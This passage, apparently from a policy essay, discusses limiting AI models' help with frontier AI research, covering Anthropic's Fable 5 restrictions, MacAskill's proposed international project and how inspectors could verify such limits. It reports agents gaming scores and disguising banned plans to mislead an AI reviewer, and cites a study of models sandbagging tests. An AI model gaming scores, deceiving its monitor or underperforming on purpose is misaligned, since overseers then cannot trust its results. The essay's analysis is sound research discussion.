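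A capped model might do fairly well by looking up the research missing from its training data. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, each run began with a survey of earlier research, written by four other agents. Removing the survey from a run on sycophancy lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so this is weak evidence that a good survey matters more than internet access. Without the survey, a capped model would probably score below 20.7%, because the agents tested had already learned a great deal about machine learning in training.

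People could also supply the ideas. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A capped model would presumably benefit more from such help, since it would have fewer ideas of its own. It could then write the code and run the tests, but it might be slow to notice when an idea was failing for a reason any machine learning researcher would recognize.

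Writing training examples may be the part of safety research that a cap harms least. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not propose new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset had around 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The early version had already had some alignment training, so the examples account for only part of that score. But a capped model that wrote well and understood what honest behaviour looks like might do much of this work if engineers handled the training.

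All these tasks had automatic scores. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research are too vague to score automatically and hard for people to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work on them that contains systematic errors, and a developer might then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. If so, a cap would prevent a smaller amount of valuable safety research than the agents' output suggests.

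A simple calculation shows what a cap would have to achieve to leave safety research better off. Suppose that people do one unit of safety research a year and AI agents add *a* units. Without a cap, there are T years before some dangerous level of capability. With one, there are T′ years, but the agents do only a share *k* of their former work. The cap leaves time for more safety research if

T′ / T > (1 + a) / (1 + ka)

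If agents double the pace of safety research (a = 1) and the cap makes them useless for it (k = 0), the cap has to at least double the available time. If they keep half their usefulness, a third more time is enough. This calculation treats all safety research as interchangeable. But some problems may appear only in later models, and extra years before those models exist would do little to solve them.

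### A vetted version for safety research

To address this problem, Millidge proposed training a specialist in alignment research after the general model had passed its safety tests. The relearning experiments suggest that a developer could do this quickly. The developer could create the specialist only when it was needed and delete it afterwards. But the extra training might change the model's behaviour, so the developer would have to repeat the safety tests on the specialist.

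A developer could instead keep an unrestricted version from the start and let only approved people use it. This avoids retraining, but the developer then always has a model that can do frontier AI research. The same is true if it uses a removable module that it can switch back on.

In either case, the developer would have to control the experiments as well as vet the users, because an approved safety researcher could use the same DPO script to make a model more capable. Chen and colleagues' system is a partial example of such control. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read each program before it ran, and the scoring program tested only methods with this approval. A developer could add a rule that agents may measure progress only on approved safety tests.

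Such a check would not be perfect. Chen and colleagues found that the agent had cheated in 39 of the study's 1,601 trajectories, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. None of those eight methods reached the top three for its failure, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

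Anthropic already sells a model in two versions, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organizations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

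Anthropic's help pages describe no equivalent programme for AI safety research. One would be harder to design because safety researchers need nearly everything a rival developer would want, whereas biologists who study vaccines don't need most of what a weapon-maker would want.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the company disclosed that it would limit the model's help with frontier language model development. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the limits would be invisible to users, unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The passage, which Lambert reprints in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning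 a small number of weights.

Anthropic said its reason was the risk of speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It was especially concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms alone would not stop companies willing to break them, so Anthropic wanted to enforce the ban with software.

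The original system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. This could be a large share of those organizations' work. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. They probably use Claude more heavily than average, which would make the true share lower.

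The protests began within hours. Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that critics included both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies.

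Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out that a developer who got bad advice could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5 properly or do AI research in the public interest. A safety researcher could also unknowingly test a deliberately weakened model and publish a false result.

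Anthropic backed down late on June 10. It apologized and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, and that it had chosen one to release the model quickly with few false alarms (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

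This is a real trade-off, but a poor reason to hide the limits. Anthropic warned that the visible version might wrongly flag more requests at first, so the 0.03% estimate may not apply to it.

Critics disagreed about whether openness was enough. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop all of these refusals. Mowshowitz thought the secrecy had been a serious mistake, but argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, for safety or competitive reasons. His position is more convincing on the company's rights, but it doesn't settle whether the limits make AI development safer.

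### The current rule

The visible limits still applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives distributed training infrastructure, machine learning chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips as examples of restricted work. It does not mention pretraining pipelines, which were in the June system card, but its list may not be complete.

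In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request switches to an Opus model by default, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request fails unless the customer has set up a fallback. The classifiers also check files, search results and everything else the model reads, so a training script in a project folder could trigger the switch even if the user asked about something else. Anthropic charges customers for requests that the AI-development classifier stops before any answer appears. It says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are rarer in this category than in some others.

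Anthropic has extended the rule to a less expensive model, Opus 5.5. According to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for frontier model development and falls back to Opus 5, which has no such classifiers.

The rule for Fable 5.2, released in November, is less clear. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but not for AI development. It also advertises the model for machine learning, including experiments that repeatedly try to improve a score. This is compatible with the old rule, which allowed most machine learning work. The page is too general to show whether Anthropic dropped the limits or kept them without mentioning them there.

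### Limits that bind only outsiders

Jeremy Howard responded to the limits on Fable 5 by proposing that the leading company not use its best model for frontier research, but let everyone else use it. In the thread that Willison quotes, he complained that Anthropic would keep using the model for this work itself, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

The system card supports his description of who was free to use the model. Before the release of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, Anthropic's staff used it extensively, including to investigate new ways to steer models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The acceleration may therefore have been modest in June, but the limits on Fable 5 did not reduce it.

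Howard's proposed ban is less convincing than his account of the problem. He says the ban would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", but the second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would become the new frontier. The ban would then apply to that company, and the companies behind it could repeat the process. This might spread power more evenly without slowing progress.

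Restricting outsiders makes more sense if the main danger is that careless companies will catch up, because the leading company's advantage then gives it time to be careful. In its stated reason, Anthropic mentions the overall pace of development but emphasizes other developers, which fits the measure it chose.

Withholding machine learning research material from training would address Howard's complaint directly. If Anthropic had done this, its own researchers would have had the same weakened model as its customers, provided that they kept no unfiltered version. It would also have been harder to accuse the company of using safety to protect its lead. But a developer that weakens its own researchers' model gives up much more, so developers are less likely to choose withholding.

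Access limits are easier to correct than withheld data, however. Anthropic changed its policy on AI development in two days. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to limit false alarms. A company that had withheld too much biology data from pretraining would have to train the model further or start again.

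Outsiders can also still get useful help from weaker models when access to a stronger one is limited. In June, Fable 5's flagged requests were answered by Opus 4.8, the weaker model that ran Chen and colleagues' agents. An outside safety team could therefore have repeated most of their study without Fable 5. A rival could also have used Opus 4.8 to improve its own models, so the limit mainly denied outsiders the capabilities that Fable 5 had beyond those of Opus 4.8.

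### The burden on medicine, science and business

Most people who use machine learning aren't trying to build a better language model. A hospital may train a network to detect tumours in scans, and a shop may train one to predict sales. Ready, who runs a small travel app, objected to the secrecy because of his own work. He trained the app's reranker, which puts search results in order, and he fine-tunes CLIP, a model that links images with text. He notes that CLIP was frontier research five years ago. A rule based on today's frontier could therefore cover ordinary product development later, unless the developer keeps revising it.

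The table gives the likely effect of each kind of limit on five users. These are judgements, since nobody appears to have measured the effects.

| User | Access limit like Fable 5's | Narrow withholding | Broad withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop that predicts sales | None, apart from false alarms | Very little | Some, mainly in choosing and checking a method |
| A travel app that fine-tunes a search model | Probably none, but the boundary may be unclear | Little | Large |
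| A hospital that trains a scan reader | Probably none | Little | Large |
| A laboratory that designs proteins with neural networks | Small, but the separate biology limits may block the work | Little | Large |
| A university that pretrains small language models | A weaker model for some tasks | Large | Large |

Goldman reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would become less helpful to people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The limit on frontier model development probably affects few of these people, because they rarely build pretraining infrastructure or design chips. The biology limits are a much bigger obstacle for them. Even after the August changes, Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. A scientist who trains neural networks to design drugs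 can run into both sets of limits, though verified life-science organizations can apply for fuller access.

False alarms add to the burden. When Fable 5 was new, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the weaker model answered instead. By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback of any kind, so most customers noticed little. But that average doesn't show how customers differ, and a company that works in a restricted field may trigger the classifiers every day.

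Broad withholding would be a heavier burden because users couldn't apply for a better-informed version of the model unless the developer made one. A shop that wanted a sales forecast could give the model a textbook and the documentation for a software library, and a model with strong general programming skills might then produce a decent forecast. Reference material would be less likely to help a hospital training a network to detect tumours in scans. If the data include several scans from each patient and the model assigns scans at random to training and testing, the network can score well by recognizing patients instead of tumours. An experienced machine learning engineer would check for this, but a model without that background might write flawless code and report an accuracy that doesn't hold for new patients.

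Users would also have no warning, because a filtered model can't reliably flag gaps in its own knowledge, whereas an access limit can display a notice whenever it takes effect. Rathi and Radford's medical models gave wrong answers when they could have answered "I don't know". A developer that withheld machine learning material would therefore need to tell customers what it had left out and which tasks the model shouldn't be trusted with. It could also keep an older, unfiltered model available for ordinary work, as Anthropic does with Opus. That would spare hospitals and small businesses much of the harm, but AI researchers could use the older model too.

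## Who would have reason to adopt such limits, and how they could be checked

A company has little reason to withhold machine learning material from its own models unless its rivals must do the same. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed such a rule for all companies in January 2026, in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*.

### A monopoly on one kind of training

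Under MacAskill's proposal, only an international project could carry out training runs that both use more than a set amount of computing power and aim at AI that could meaningfully automate machine learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, and governments might subsidize those that help society respond to AI, such as forecasting models.

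MacAskill suggests two versions. In the more restrictive one, a company needs permission for any run above the threshold, and gets it only if it is trustworthy, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the other, companies don't need permission, but it is illegal to make a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves this automation.

MacAskill thinks such a rule could be enforced without an exact definition of the banned abilities. Very few companies can afford such large runs, so the project could audit each model regularly during training and place its own supervisors inside the company. Cheating would be unattractive because a whistleblower might expose it, the penalties could include prison or a ban on further training, and companies could still make large profits from permitted models. He compares the rule to laws against financial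 fraud, which work although they can't specify every form of fraud.

The comparison to fraud is convincing for a company that secretly builds an AI researcher. It is less convincing for a company whose model becomes good at research as a by-product of training on general coding, because fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. That company would have kept a promise not to try to build an AI researcher, but it would still have broken a law that banned models with that ability.

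MacAskill concedes that the rule might fail to cover every dangerous ability and that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. The relearning experiments suggest that the second risk is serious. By the earlier estimate, restoring research knowledge to a large model would take 9 × 10²⁰ calculations, far fewer than a frontier training run uses, so the threshold would have to include the computing power used to train the original model. In the summary for Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill says he is uncertain whether the idea is technically feasible.

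### Why developers want this ability

The leading companies are trying to build the ability that MacAskill would reserve for an international project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, a task on which a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The models' average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

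Anthropic has since presented this work to investors as a competitive advantage. In a November video for its first public sale of shares, which Willison transcribed, the company describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. Multipliers compound, so two fourfold ones would reduce the computing power needed to one-sixteenth. Anthropic says rivals find this advantage hard to copy, and it expects Claude to discover multipliers by itself.

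According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's share prospectus goes further. By his reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says that without it the company will lose to its rivals. Prospectuses tend to list every possible risk, so this may overstate what the company expects.

OpenAI describes the same pressure. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company focuses its research on self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He also says greatly accelerating this research may not be the right collective choice, and he wants mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same day, reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of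 AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. This figure measures the agents' running time, which may be a poor guide to their useful output.

### What a company gains or loses by acting alone

If AI doubled the pace of research at every company that used it, a company that gave it up would progress half as fast as its rivals and fall six months further behind each year. The British government estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. If the gap were the same in AI research and stayed constant, the company would fall from the frontier to the level of open-weight models in 8 to 14 months.

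The rest of the world would gain little if one company adopted such limits alone. Anthropic writes that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company leads. The July statement by employees, reprinted by Clark in *Import AI 467*, says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

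Withholding data and tasks might not slow the company that did it, because its researchers could download an open-weight model, or pay for a rival's, and use that to build the next restricted model. OpenAI's figures show how easily a research team can switch models. In August, the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models made up for about 85% of the loss.

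The limits would still have some value if only one company adopted them. That company could publish the first comparison of filtered and unfiltered models, and other companies would learn the drawbacks of withholding. Anyone who stole the restricted model would also get less help with AI research. These are good reasons to train one such model as an experiment, but probably not to rely on it for the company's own work.

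A rule binding every company would remove the fear of falling behind, if each believed the others were obeying it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off cooperating but each has a reason to defect. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

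*Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical study that Clark describes, examines this problem with two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each wants to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If they trust each other too little, they race until the disaster happens. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. This problem disappears once detection is fast enough. The real situation is harder than the model, since there are more than two companies and nobody knows how large the risk is.

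### What an inspector could examine

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with limits on AI research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under that treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. One of the 28 mechanisms would prevent AI chips from running unapproved models. A developer might use data filtering or unlearning to get a model approved, though Scher warns that neither is robust yet.

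An inspector could check a filtered corpus by running the developer's filter on known examples, then examining a random sample of the text it let through. In the earlier example of a 15-trillion-token corpus, a filter that caught 95% of the machine learning text missed an amount equal to about 0.025% of the corpus. If all documents were the same length, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 25 on machine learning. A filter that caught only 80% would leave about 100, so the inspector could easily tell the two filters apart.

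A small, deliberate violation would be harder to find. The earlier estimate was that 1.5 billion tokens might restore the missing knowledge. Hiding that many in the corpus would raise the expected count from 25 to 35, which could be due to chance. In a sample of a million documents, the count would rise from 250 to 350, which would be hard to explain by chance. But sampling is useless if the developer shows the inspector one corpus and trains on another.

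Sampling could also miss synthetic data from an unrestricted model. Such a model could write thousands of worked examples about improving a chemical process, with noisy measurements, fair comparisons and decisions to abandon a failing approach. These examples would teach research habits without mentioning machine learning. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may produce it or the subjects it covers. AI-text detectors could help enforce a limit on the amount, but the inspector would need reliable records to know which model wrote the text.

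An inspector could read the list of tasks used in reinforcement learning and run their scoring scripts. This would expose competitions like those in MLE-bench, but not tasks that teach experimentation under another label, such as getting a simulated body to walk. It would also miss any task left off the list. The inspector could compare the computing power needed for the listed tasks with the developer's total use, but a small secret run might not show up. Cai and colleagues' whole training run, for example, took only 25,600 attempts.

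An inspector could use training logs to check that the finished model was trained on the approved data. Before training, the developer would give the inspector a digital fingerprint of the corpus, which would change if anyone altered the text. During training, the developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals. The inspector could then rerun randomly chosen segments of the training and check that the same data produced nearly the same weights.

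If a training run had 1,000 equal segments and the inspector repeated 100 of them, the check would use about a tenth as much computing power as the original run. It would almost certainly catch a violation spread over 50 segments, but would have only a 10% chance of catching one confined to a single segment. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 1.5 billion tokens would fit easily into one segment. Scher says that methods for verifying which data trained a model still need more research.

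Logs also cover only the machines that an inspector knows about. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a design in which a second computer attached to each chip monitors what it does, so inspectors would not have to trust the developer's records. But a developer could copy the weights to an unmonitored cluster and retrain them there. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models each took less than 10²¹ calculations to develop, which is less than the capacity of eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Restoring research knowledge is estimated to take about the same number of calculations, although a large model would need more memory than eight H100s have.

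An inspector could give the model a fixed amount of training on machine learning papers and recorded experiments, then test it on a benchmark such as PostTrainBench. This would expose shallow unlearning, and it wouldn't depend on the developer's records being accurate. It would also help with models that deliberately do badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers couldn't reliably identify such models. Brief training on the test task restored these models' performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't underperforming on purpose. The inspector wouldn't need to tell the two apart if the limit applied to the score after retraining.

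It would be hard to choose how much retraining a test should allow. Almost every capable model might fail if the test allowed as much as a frontier developer could do, but a test that allowed much less would show only that someone with few resources would struggle to retrain the model to do AI research. Even a low score wouldn't prove that the ability was absent, because, as Scher says, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

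Inspectors could also look at how the company does its research. OpenAI wants companies to be required to report publicly on their progress towards AI self-improvement. If a company said its model was poor at research, but its staff used three workdays of agent time for each workday of their own, an inspector could ask which model the agents ran on.

### Who would do the inspecting

These checks would give inspectors access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Scher notes a domestic precedent, the resident inspectors that the United States has kept at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators but not to slow down by itself.

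Inspection between rival countries would be more difficult. Uppsala University (2026) found that in 95% of bilateral treaties with inspections, the two sides inspect each other. An agreement between the United States and China that followed this pattern would let each country's inspectors examine the other's training data. One possible solution, described in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), combines special monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre for private computations. In the jointly verified centre, a classifier could search a corpus and report only how much banned text it found. According to the report, verification of AI development in data centres is possible within a few years, given serious effort.

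Governments might still choose to limit only what is easy to see. War on the Rocks notes that negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. An AI treaty could similarly restrict large data centres, which are visible, but not training data and tasks.

### Rules on inputs and rules on results

A rule could ban certain training data or tasks, or it could ban models that score above a limit on tests of AI research. Scher suggests combining the two. In his example, no more than 5% of the training data could be code, and the finished model would have to score below a set limit on the tests.

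His limit on all code is easier to check than a ban on machine learning code, because a classifier can tell code from prose much more easily than it can tell what the code is for. But it would also do more damage. Aryabumi and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on so little code would lose some of the general coding ability that withholding is supposed to preserve.

A ban on machine learning training data and a cap on test scores can lead to different results for the same model. Suppose a model trained without any machine learning text or tasks is an excellent programmer, and scores 40% on PostTrainBench after reading a library's documentation. The model would be legal under the data ban, and the company could use it for as much AI research as it liked. If the law instead banned scores above 25%, the model would be illegal even though the company had withheld everything it was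 supposed to. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been in a similar position under a limit on hacking, since it solved 81% of Moonshot's test after the company removed security data.

The company would have no more machine learning data to remove. In the earlier equation, withholding leaves R = aG, so to keep research ability R below a limit r\*, the company would have to keep general ability G below r\*/a. As general ability grows, a fixed limit on research scores would therefore come to limit coding and reasoning too. If the company instead lowered the score with refusal training or unlearning, the inspector would have to test the model after retraining.

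A ban on machine learning data could also cover models that MacAskill's computing threshold would exempt. For example, a university might break the ban by training a small model on machine learning papers, even though the model would be far too weak to do research.

A rule on inputs is fairer to developers than a rule on results, because they know before training what they must leave out. A rule on results is closer to what regulators care about, but a company may not find out that it has broken the rule until it has paid for the training. Audits during training, as MacAskill proposes, would reduce that risk. Regulators could also compromise by making the data rule binding and treating a high score as a reason to investigate, which is how Scher would use unexplained gains in ability. If the investigation found no banned data, they would still have to decide whether the company could use the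 model.
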